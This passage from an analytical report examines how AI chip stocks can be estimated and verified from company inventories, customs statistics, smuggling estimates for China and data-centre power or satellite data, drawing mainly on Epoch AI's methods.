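The inputs to a chip also come weeks before its sale. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the resulting chips are sold, and that packaging begins about 8 weeks before the sale. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, Epoch AI assigns ten-thirteenths of the wafers used for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter and three-thirteenths to the same quarter. For packaging and memory, it uses a simpler split, with two-thirds in the previous quarter and one-third in the same quarter.

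Suppose that a company sells 1 million chips in the first quarter and 1.2 million in the second. The wafers that TSMC finishes for it in the first quarter are enough for:

3/13 × 1,000,000 + 10/13 × 1,200,000 ≈ 1,154,000 chips

Comparing those wafers with first-quarter sales would make it look as if 154,000 chips were missing, when the company was just growing. The size of this false gap also depends on a lag that nobody knows exactly. Epoch AI's FAQ on the data gives 12 weeks for wafers instead of 10, which would raise the gap to about 185,000 chips. Annual totals are less affected than quarterly ones.

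Even so, one quarterly gap coincided with stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of the world's $7.5 billion HBM supply did not go to any of the four companies that Epoch AI tracks. On 2 December, the United States announced restrictions on HBM exports to China and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Without those shipments, the gap is $0.95 billion to $1.35 billion, compared with about $0.94 billion in the following quarter.

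The stockpile stood out because it was about a fifth of the world's memory supply for the quarter. Epoch AI also knew from press reports that Chinese companies had been buying memory. Without those reports, the same gap could have come from purchases by smaller chip designers, memory that suppliers had not yet delivered, or an error in the estimate of total supply.

### Turning a dollar inventory into chips

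A maker's production equals its sales plus the change in its own stock. Nvidia and AMD publish their inventories, but in dollars and for the whole company.

Nvidia's inventory in January 2026 was $21.4 billion, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in work in progress and $8.8 billion in finished goods. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80 per cent of each amount relates to AI chips, because they make up about that share of Nvidia's revenue. It then divides by the cost of making a chip, because Nvidia records inventory at cost. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so goods it sells for $4 cost it about $1.

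Of the three categories, only finished goods count as chips for the balance. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up half of the raw materials for AI chips, with a range of 30 to 70 per cent. Work in progress includes both bare dies and nearly complete chips. An unfinished chip spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting and about eight weeks in packaging and final tests, so Epoch AI assumes that around 70 per cent of this stock already has its memory.

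Nvidia's H20 provided a test of the method. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of its Hopper chips, for China, and the United States stopped its export there in April 2025. Nvidia then wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory, reducing the value of the stock in its accounts. At Epoch AI's estimate of the manufacturing cost, this is 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave. Dividing the write-down by the H20's selling price of about $12,000 would have given only 160,000. The agreement is good evidence for using manufacturing cost, provided that the independent reports were not based on the write-down.

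A count based on sales would have missed those chips. Nvidia was selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter at the time, so the unsold stock was nearly two quarters' worth. The write-down also removed the chips from later inventory figures, even though they still existed. A chip valued at nothing in a company's accounts can still work and be sold later. AMD took an $800 million charge on a similar chip for China, the MI308X, and later reversed $360 million of it when it received export licences and sold some of the chips.

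The H200 provides a second test. According to Reuters, Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell to China once it had permission. Epoch AI estimates that each costs $3,480 to make, so the stock would be worth about $2.4 billion at cost, which fits within Nvidia's $8.8 billion of finished goods. At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly offering, it would be worth $18.9 billion, more than twice the finished goods total. This test is weaker than the H20 one because almost any number of H200s up to about 2.5 million would also have fitted at cost.

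Sales figures did not reveal this stock, because they fell while Nvidia apparently kept making the chips. IFP notes that recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, and to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed 45 per cent of the unsold H200s in the third quarter of 2025, which would be 315,000 chips, about two and a half times the number of H100s and H200s it sold that quarter. Nvidia made another 250,000 H200s in early 2026, and IFP estimated that the stock would be about 950,000 if none had been sold.

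Outsiders cannot easily tell what happened to these H200s afterwards, because Nvidia does not report its inventory by model. Nvidia's November 2026 outlook, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in the coming quarter. Nvidia may still have had many of the chips, or it may have sold them elsewhere.

Excluding the H200s, Nvidia's finished goods in January came to about $6.4 billion. If three-quarters of that was AI chips costing $6,400 each to make, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the Blackwell B200, Nvidia held roughly 750,000 of them. The true number was probably lower, since most were likely B300s, which have more memory and cost more to make. Including the H200s, Nvidia could still have had over a million legitimate finished chips that did not appear in its sales.

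### Nvidia's inventory in 2026

Nvidia reported that its inventory had grown to $25.8 billion by 26 April 2026. A copy of its next quarterly filing on the financial data site OpenCapital lists $31.6 billion on 26 July, $10.2 billion more than in January. At $6,400 a chip, that increase would be worth 1.6 million chips.

But 78 per cent of the July inventory was raw materials and work in progress rather than finished chips, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*. Finished goods must then have been about $7 billion, down about a fifth from $8.8 billion in January, even though total inventory rose by almost half. OpenCapital's *Raw materials* shows that raw materials had reached $6.65 billion by April, up 74.6 per cent in one quarter. Nvidia was buying scarce memory ahead of its next generation of chips,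 Vera Rubin. Memory prices were also rising, so some of the increase in dollar value may not have come from more physical goods.

The next quarter's sales suggest that Nvidia's July inventory was ordinary. Revenue in the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion, and at Nvidia's reported margin the goods sold cost about $29 billion, so the inventory was only slightly more than one quarter's supply. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of the revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*) and presumably used up some of the parts that Nvidia held in July. Shilov also reports that Nvidia's commitments had grown to $390 billion. These are largely promises of future purchases, so they don't belong in a count of existing chips.

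AMD's inventory is harder to interpret because it includes processors for servers and personal computers as well as Instinct AI chips. AMD had $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Instinct chips made up between 15 and 70 per cent of that, or $375 million to $1.75 billion. Most of AMD's work in progress in December 2025 probably became chips that it sold in the next quarter, so an analyst who counts those sales should leave out that work in progress to avoid counting chips twice.

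A government would not need most of these assumptions. It could require the companies to report their stocks by model, and the makers could check the totals against the identifiers added to chips at the factory. IFP recommends something similar for export licences and lists questions about orders and prices that officials could ask applicants privately.

### Stocks that do not appear in the designer's accounts

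Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold their finished chips until delivery, so the chips do not appear as inventory on Google's or Amazon's balance sheets. Broadcom's inventory could in principle be used to estimate how many chips are awaiting delivery to Google, but it also includes products for other customers.

Epoch AI instead projects the next quarter's sales and works backwards to the number of chips that must already have been in production. For early 2026, it estimated that Google would receive 441,000 TPUs, with a 90 per cent range of 261,000 to 628,000. For Amazon, it extrapolated from 2025 growth to estimate 390,000 Trainium chips, plus or minus 30 per cent. This method can work when production flows smoothly to a known buyer, but it could not reveal a stockpile because it assumes the buyer soon receives everything the factories make.

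Chinese makers vary in how much they disclose. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, publishes how many units it makes and sells. In 2025 it made 127,673 and sold 117,436, so its inventory should have grown by about 10,000. Few other figures in the industry allow such a direct calculation.

Even these numbers are open to interpretation because they cover all of Cambricon's products. Its reported growth rates imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 units and sold about 38,900. Epoch AI attributes the difference of 13,900 to small chips for devices outside data centres, partly because other analysts had put sales of Cambricon's main AI chip at about 25,000. The inventory identity alone would instead suggest that Cambricon sold 13,900 units made in earlier years.

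A state that wanted to conceal its chips could stop its companies from publishing such figures. Outsiders would then have to rely on what they knew about factories, imported parts and machinery. They are already close to this situation with Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips.

### Huawei's stored dies

Huawei's main AI chips in 2024 and 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one processor die, and the 910C, which has two. Huawei outsourced their production to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but SMIC struggled at first to make enough good dies. American export controls barred Huawei from using TSMC, but it obtained TSMC-made Ascend dies through intermediaries. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis's Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million, and they call the stored dies a "die bank".

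SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 450,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, which would have used 550,000 dies. For 2025, it forecast 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, which would use about 1.46 million more, bringing the two-year total to roughly 2 million. TSMC's dies alone would have been enough for all of these chips, with about 900,000 left in the bank, not counting any dies that SMIC made.

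That remainder depends heavily on how many packages failed. If one in five did, Huawei would have used 2.5 million dies to make the same number of chips, and the surplus of TSMC dies would shrink to 400,000. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

They considered memory the tighter constraint. They estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. At eight stacks each, that would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but that Huawei would finish only 805,000 chips because it lacked the memory for more. Elsewhere they estimate that it could have finished 1.175 million with enough memory. Depending on the figure used, dies for 370,000 to 700,000 chips would have been left without memory.

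Their figures also leave some memory unaccounted for. A 910B uses four stacks, so the chips SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 needed about 8 million of the 13 million stacks. The other 5 million would be enough for about 600,000 more 910Cs, yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Some of the missing memory probably went to other Chinese chip designers, and failed packages would have wasted more. The published numbers don't show how much, and some of it could equally have been in storage.

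The 13 million may also be incomplete. Patel and colleagues describe suppliers that sent HBM to China attached to non-working chips so that buyers could remove the memory. They thought this route had closed but that others might exist.

A balance that begins with finished chips misses stored dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a country could accumulate in separate warehouses. Once it had both, and enough packaging capacity, it could start producing chips in about two months. An agreement that limited AI chips would therefore need separate accounts for dies and HBM, as well as visits to packaging plants.

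### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The table compares SemiAnalysis's forecast, Epoch AI's conclusion, and the figures Epoch AI collected from Bloomberg, the US Commerce Department and the investment firm Bernstein.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascend chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
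| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | Not given |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips that China made without foreign dies or memory. If so, the figure could be roughly right and still leave out most of the chips Huawei finished. Patel and colleagues consider 200,000 far too low. Epoch AI gives more weight to SemiAnalysis because its account is much more detailed, so the two figures near 800,000 are not independent.

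Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 530,000 H100e of computing capacity, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. The range mostly reflects doubts about the SemiAnalysis numbers and the chips' speed. It would be much wider if Epoch AI gave serious weight to the lower estimates in the table.

Forecasts for 2026 pointed to a sharp fall in Chinese production. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, or about 190,000 to 230,000 H100e. In March 2026, IFP estimated that a million H200s would give China about four times the computing power it could manufacture itself that year. Since an H200 counts as one H100e, this implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100e. The two forecasts are close, but both may rest on similar assumptions about memory.

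If the 5 million unexplained HBM stacks were still in storage, Huawei could have made about three times as many 910Cs in 2026 as the SemiAnalysis forecast allowed.

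## Goods in transit, re-exports and smuggling

For a country that makes no AI chips, the balance depends mostly on imports and re-exports. Company accounts are based on invoices and ownership, and customs records cover goods that cross a border, but neither gives the number of chips. Smuggled chips may be missing from both or listed under a false name, so researchers have estimated their number from court cases and market reports.

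### Where the invoice goes

In the three months to 27 July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to customers in Singapore, which was 22 per cent of its revenue and nearly four times what it billed to mainland China and Hong Kong. Nvidia's filing for the quarter explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that "our products are almost always shipped elsewhere". Counting the billings as Singapore's imports would therefore wrongly place some 340,000 chips there in a single quarter, at $30,000 each. Customers based in the United States placed over 99 per cent of the orders, by value, for export-controlled data-centre computing products billed in Singapore. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, gave much the same figure on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

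The remaining 1 per cent was worth at most about $100 million, or some 3,400 chips. The disclosure still doesn't show where the other chips went, because an American cloud company can have its servers delivered to Malaysia or Norway.

Nvidia has since changed how it divides its revenue by country. In the *Segment Information* note to its accounts for the year to 25 January 2026, it uses the location of each customer's headquarters and warns that the shipping location may differ. The new method removes the Singapore distortion but counts every chip that an American company installs abroad as an American sale.

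Taiwan's figures show a similar difference between orders and shipments. American customers placed export orders worth $268.3 billion with Taiwanese companies in 2025, according to Taiwan News. Taiwan's finance ministry recorded $198.3 billion of exports to the United States that year, according to Focus Taiwan. Some of the $70 billion difference must be goods ordered late in the year and not yet shipped. Taiwanese companies also have factories in other countries, so some of the goods may have been shipped from there.

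### What customs codes cover

Most countries classify traded goods with the Harmonized System (HS), whose six-digit codes are the most detailed they share. None is specific to AI chips. de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, used three codes as a proxy. Code 8471.50 covers processing units, including complete servers. Code 8471.80 covers other computer units, including the baseboards that hold a server's AI chips, and 8473.30 covers parts and accessories, including graphics cards. All three also cover goods unrelated to AI.

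The United States has a more detailed code for graphics processors, but recorded imports under it are far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think this is probably because most of the chips arrive inside cards or servers.

Counting items doesn't solve the problem either. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a March ruling by U.S. Customs and Border Protection, places Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack under code 8471.50. The rack has 18 trays with four GPUs each, so one imported item can contain 72 AI chips, while another item with the same code may contain none.

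The same chip can also cross several borders. It might leave Taiwan on a baseboard, enter Mexico for assembly, and reach the United States in a finished rack. World trade under the three codes came to more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, over three times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same period. Ordinary servers, other companies' chips, and chips counted more than once as they cross borders each account for some of the difference.

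Governments could define narrower codes. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection, since 15 January 2026 American importers have had to use a special tariff heading for certain chips that meet limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and for products containing them. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that a White House fact sheet described the tariff as applying to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. A similar heading for every controlled model, in every country on the chip route, would make the imports term much easier to measure, though the measurement would still depend on honest declarations.

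### Whose export, whose import

Statisticians check trade figures by comparing one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports, which they call mirror statistics. The two rarely match, even when everyone reports correctly.

One reason is that, under the United Nations recommendations that UN Comtrade summarises, an importer records the country where the goods originated, while an exporter records the last destination it knows of. Suppose that a Taiwanese factory sells 1,000 servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sends them on to Malaysia. If all three countries follow the rules, Taiwan records 1,000 exported to Singapore, Singapore records 1,000 re-exported to Malaysia, and Malaysia records 1,000 imported from Taiwan. Malaysia's import then has no matching export in Taiwan's records, and Singapore's re-export has no matching import in Malaysia's.

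Re-exports are among the most important and least understood causes of mismatches between countries' trade figures, according to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026). For example, the UK government found a difference of $20.9 billion in 2023 between British imports from the United States and the matching American exports. When it sorted the imports by the country that dispatched them instead of the country of origin, the difference fell to $4.6 billion.

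Valuation and timing also make export and import figures differ. Exporters usually leave out the cost of international freight and insurance, while importers usually include it, which makes the import figure higher. Goods on the way appear in the exporter's figures first, and according to UN Comtrade they can then spend months in a customs warehouse.

### Taiwan and the United States in 2025

Server trade between Taiwan and the United States is a good test because it is very large and neither government has much reason to hide it. The table shows totals in billions of dollars for January to July 2025, summed from monthly figures in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

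| Customs code | Taiwan's recorded exports | US recorded imports | Exports minus imports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8471.50, processing units | 19.12 | 27.57 | −8.45 |
| 8471.80, other units | 32.72 | 8.82 | 23.90 |
| 8473.30, parts | 9.64 | 23.02 | −13.38 |
| **All three** | **61.48** | **59.41** | **2.07** |

Under code 8471.80 alone, the equipment recorded as leaving Taiwan exceeds the equipment recorded as arriving by $23.9 billion. Adding the three codes together removes $21.8 billion of this gap, so about nine-tenths of it probably reflects equipment that arrived under a different code.

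Timing could explain the remaining $2.07 billion, because growing trade creates a cut-off error:

false gap = days in transit × (daily exports at the end − daily exports at the start)

Taiwan's exports under the three codes rose from about $158 million a day in December 2024 to $428 million a day in July 2025. With a rise of about $270 million a day, an average delay of seven or eight days between the two countries' records would produce the whole gap. A delay of that length seems plausible for goods that mostly travel by air. The monthly figures also suggest some delay. Taiwan's exports were $1.06 billion higher than American imports in December and $1.42 billion lower in January, possibly because a batch left before the new year and arrived after it.

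Valuation can't explain the gap, because adding freight would make imports larger than exports, and here imports are smaller. If the American figures include freight, the real gap is slightly bigger.

The effect of re-exports is harder to isolate. Taiwanese goods that reach America through a third country would raise American imports from Taiwan without raising Taiwan's exports to America. This may have happened in the 2025 figures for all goods. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Taiwan* gives imports of $201.4 billion, about $3 billion more than the exports Taiwan recorded. In the server figures, re-exports could be hiding a larger gap in the other direction, but the published totals don't show whether they are.

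The net gap between the same two countries' records was much larger than 3 per cent a year earlier. Over the whole of 2024, Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion of exports under the three codes and the United States recorded $47.6 billion of imports. Nearly all of the $6.9 billion difference arose between January and April. Late arrivals can't explain it, because American imports would then have exceeded Taiwan's exports later in the year, and they did not. Perhaps some goods went to a different country from the one on the export form, or American importers declared them under a fourth code. If the whole difference had been chips at $30,000 each, it would be 230,000 chips, more than the main estimates of all the chips smuggled into China that year.

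Goods in transit have become a bigger problem as trade has grown. In September 2026, the United States imported $28.4 billion of goods from Taiwan, according to FRED's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Taiwan* (2026), so a week's delay would move about $6.6 billion from one month to the next. The monthly total fell by $4.1 billion in June and rose by $5.2 billion in July.

More of the trade now also goes through Mexico. In the first seven months of 2026, the United States imported servers worth $46.9 billion from Mexico and $53.5 billion from Taiwan, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026). Many of the Mexican servers presumably contain chips from Taiwan. Comparing only Taiwanese and American trade records would miss these chips if American customs treated the assembled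 servers as Mexican.

### The suspicion about Malaysia

A sudden rise in imports can look like evidence of smuggling. Taiwanese government data showed $6.45 billion of GPUs going to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The report relied on a post on X and raised the possibility that Malaysia was becoming a new route to China.

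Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia did grow by 89.6 per cent over the year, according to ING's *Taiwan's trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand*. But Malaysia was also building data centres, and import figures are the same whether a server stays there or leaves a month later. Malaysia's re-exports were also 40.3 per cent higher in November 2025 than a year earlier, while its domestic exports had barely grown, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2025). These figures cover every kind of good, so they show only that more goods were passing through.

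Separate figures for servers would help officials follow lawful re-exports. They would be less useful against smugglers, some of whom have labelled their shipments as tea or toys. If a smuggler declares servers as toys in both countries, the mirror statistics will still agree for both toys and servers. Officials could detect the missing servers only by comparing Malaysia's recorded imports with the servers actually there.

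### Estimates of smuggling to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made one of the first detailed estimates of how many were smuggled into China. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

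The CNAS researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, which buys chips in bulk and sends some of them on to China. The number of such companies and the size of their orders came from news reports where possible.

They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. They used the quantities some sellers gave to infer a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate.

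Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China, but only about 3 per cent of the world's.

The estimate combines two models. The diversion model starts with indictments and news investigations that allege chips left lawful supply chains. The alleged diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median result is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

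The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers. Following CNAS, it assumes that each seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and it allows for larger volumes from April to July 2025, when Nvidia could not sell its H20 to China and demand for smuggled chips rose. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

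### The detection rate

Epoch AI's central assumption in the diversion model is that reporters and investigators had found 25 per cent of the diverted computing capacity, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60 per cent.) The detection rate matters so much because the model divides by it:

total smuggled = smuggling found ÷ share found

Suppose that 130,000 H100e of the alleged diversions reached China, roughly what the model's medians imply. If investigators had found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be about 160,000. At 25 per cent it would be 520,000, and at 10 per cent it would be 1.3 million. The assumed detection rate alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of eight.

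No one has measured this rate for AI chips. Epoch AI drew on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't narrow the range much.

Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. One concerns servers from the American company Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seemed to have fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Large schemes are probably easier to find than small ones. If investigators have already found most of the large ones, multiplying these two cases by four exaggerates the total, but it may not if other groups of the same size are still operating.

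Averaging the two models gives a narrower final range than either model alone. Epoch AI notes that averaging also raises the median, because both distributions have a long upper tail. The narrower range would be justified if the two models' errors were independent, but some news reports, and possibly some chips, appear in both.

The table compares Epoch AI's medians with those of CNAS for 2024 and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, for 2025.

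| Smuggled to China | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 and 30 per cent higher than the others, but its computing capacity figures are 54 per cent higher in both years because it assumes that smugglers handled more of the faster models, including many Blackwells in 2025. The ranges overlap heavily, but the overlap only weakly confirms the estimates because Zakaria built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

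### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case in Epoch AI's database is also one of the best documented. The US Department of Justice indicted several Supermicro employees and arrested an executive of the company. Prosecutors allege that the defendants directed servers worth $2.5 billion to a buyer that the indictment calls Company-1, which passed most of them to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

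The indictment is less clear about how many of the servers reached China. It specifically describes $510 million worth arriving there in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Prosecutors had not proved the charges in court when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026.

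According to the indictment, Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying. Comparing that one company's purchases with the servers in its buildings might have exposed the scheme without any information from inside China. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

### Whether a balance could narrow the range

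None of these estimates comes from comparing production with deployment. Such a comparison would be a valuable check because it would not depend on the detection rate, but it would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100e, or about 6 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's October 2025 disclosure revealed a net error of about 850,000 H100e in Epoch AI's sales model (at about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell), which is more than the median estimate of everything smuggled.

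A balance for China looks more promising, because smuggled chips would be a much larger share of the total. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e through lawful imports and its own production. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.5 million at the low end of the range and 2.8 million at the high end. Even a rough count of the chips in China could rule out one end.

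No complete count of the AI chips in China is public. De Soyres and colleagues treat the available figures on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. China's own production is also uncertain. If Huawei made 300,000 fewer H100 equivalents than Epoch AI assumes, the same count of chips in China would imply that 300,000 more H100 equivalents were smuggled in.

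Governments could learn more from balances for individual buyers in third countries. CNAS recommends that American exporters notify the government when they export controlled chips, and that owners do the same when they re-export or transfer them. Officials could then compare each buyer's total purchases with what inspectors found. This might not give a national total for smuggling, but it could reveal a buyer like Company-1 fairly quickly.

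### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing capacity in another country's data centre over the internet. American rules generally allowed this in April 2026, subject to sanctions checks and limits on certain uses. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate.

Renting chips to foreign customers would not show up in a stock-flow balance. In a hypothetical country with 112,000 installed chips, operators could rent out 40,000 of them without changing a single entry. Every chip would still be in its declared building, and an inspector who counted them would find the right number. To learn who was using the chips, officials would need the operators' customer records, and they would have to find out who controlled any shell company that had signed a contract.

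## Counting chips installed in data centres

Sales and customs records show roughly how many chips a country or company should have. The balance also requires a count of the chips installed in data centres, but no public register lists them. AI developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use, as Epoch AI (2026) notes, so outsiders estimate the number from electricity capacity, spending and satellite images.

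### Operators' own statements

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has published more about its chips than most companies. In March 2025, before listing its shares, it disclosed that it had ended 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts (MW) of capacity, up from 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW a year earlier. The 197,000 extra GPUs came with 290 MW, or 1,472 watts each. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the rest goes to the processors, networking and other equipment around it. For 2025, CoreWeave gave only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI used similar ratios of power to GPUs to estimate that CoreWeave was running about 497,000 GPUs by the end of that year.

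OpenAI has disclosed only a power figure, 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is about what the power figure covers. It is most likely IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. If it instead covers whole sites, including cooling, the IT power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

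Chip counts can be ambiguous too. Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could include chips still in boxes, but Epoch AI treats them all as deployed.

### Estimates from spending

Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest cloud and internet customers. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's capital expenditure. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing capital expenditure. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13 per cent. The check works less well for Amazon, whose capital expenditure also covers retail warehouses,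 and for Google, which spends heavily on its own TPUs.

Estimates of a company's chip count based on spending can differ considerably from those based on power capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips.

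Press reports of single purchases are also hard to use. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for a site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI puts the usual price at under $50,000 per GPU, including networking, so 400,000 should have cost about $20 billion. An analyst who knew only the $40 billion figure would have estimated at least 800,000 GPUs.

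### Satellite images and permits

From above, a large AI data centre differs from a warehouse in its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates the capacity of each unit from its type and size, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value, though it had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

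Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another analyst might count differently.

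Permits help because local governments usually require them for diesel generators, and the applications list the number and power of the generators. But the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup power than they need at peak.

Both methods measure what a building could support. A hall with working cooling and half-empty racks looks much the same from above as a full one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but heat does not give an exact chip count either.

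### From megawatts to chips at Abilene

The Abilene site, known as Stargate, houses Oracle's chips for OpenAI. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put its IT power at 824 MW. The number of chips follows from:

chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)

A GB200 server needs about 1,833 watts for each of its GPUs. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to cover the other IT equipment, giving 2,090 watts per GPU. Dividing 824 MW by 2,090 watts gives 394,000 GPUs. At 2.53 H100e each, that is about 997,000 H100e, while Epoch AI lists 1,019,000.

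Both inputs are uncertain. Six sources on Abilene gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. If the same spread applied across the whole site, its IT power would be between 779 and 1,065 MW. The IT overhead could plausibly be from 1.00 to 1.35.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IT power (MW) | 779 | 824 | 1,065 |
| Watts per GPU, with overhead | 2,475 | 2,090 | 1,833 |
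| GPUs | 315,000 | 394,000 | 581,000 |
| H100e | 797,000 | 997,000 | 1,470,000 |

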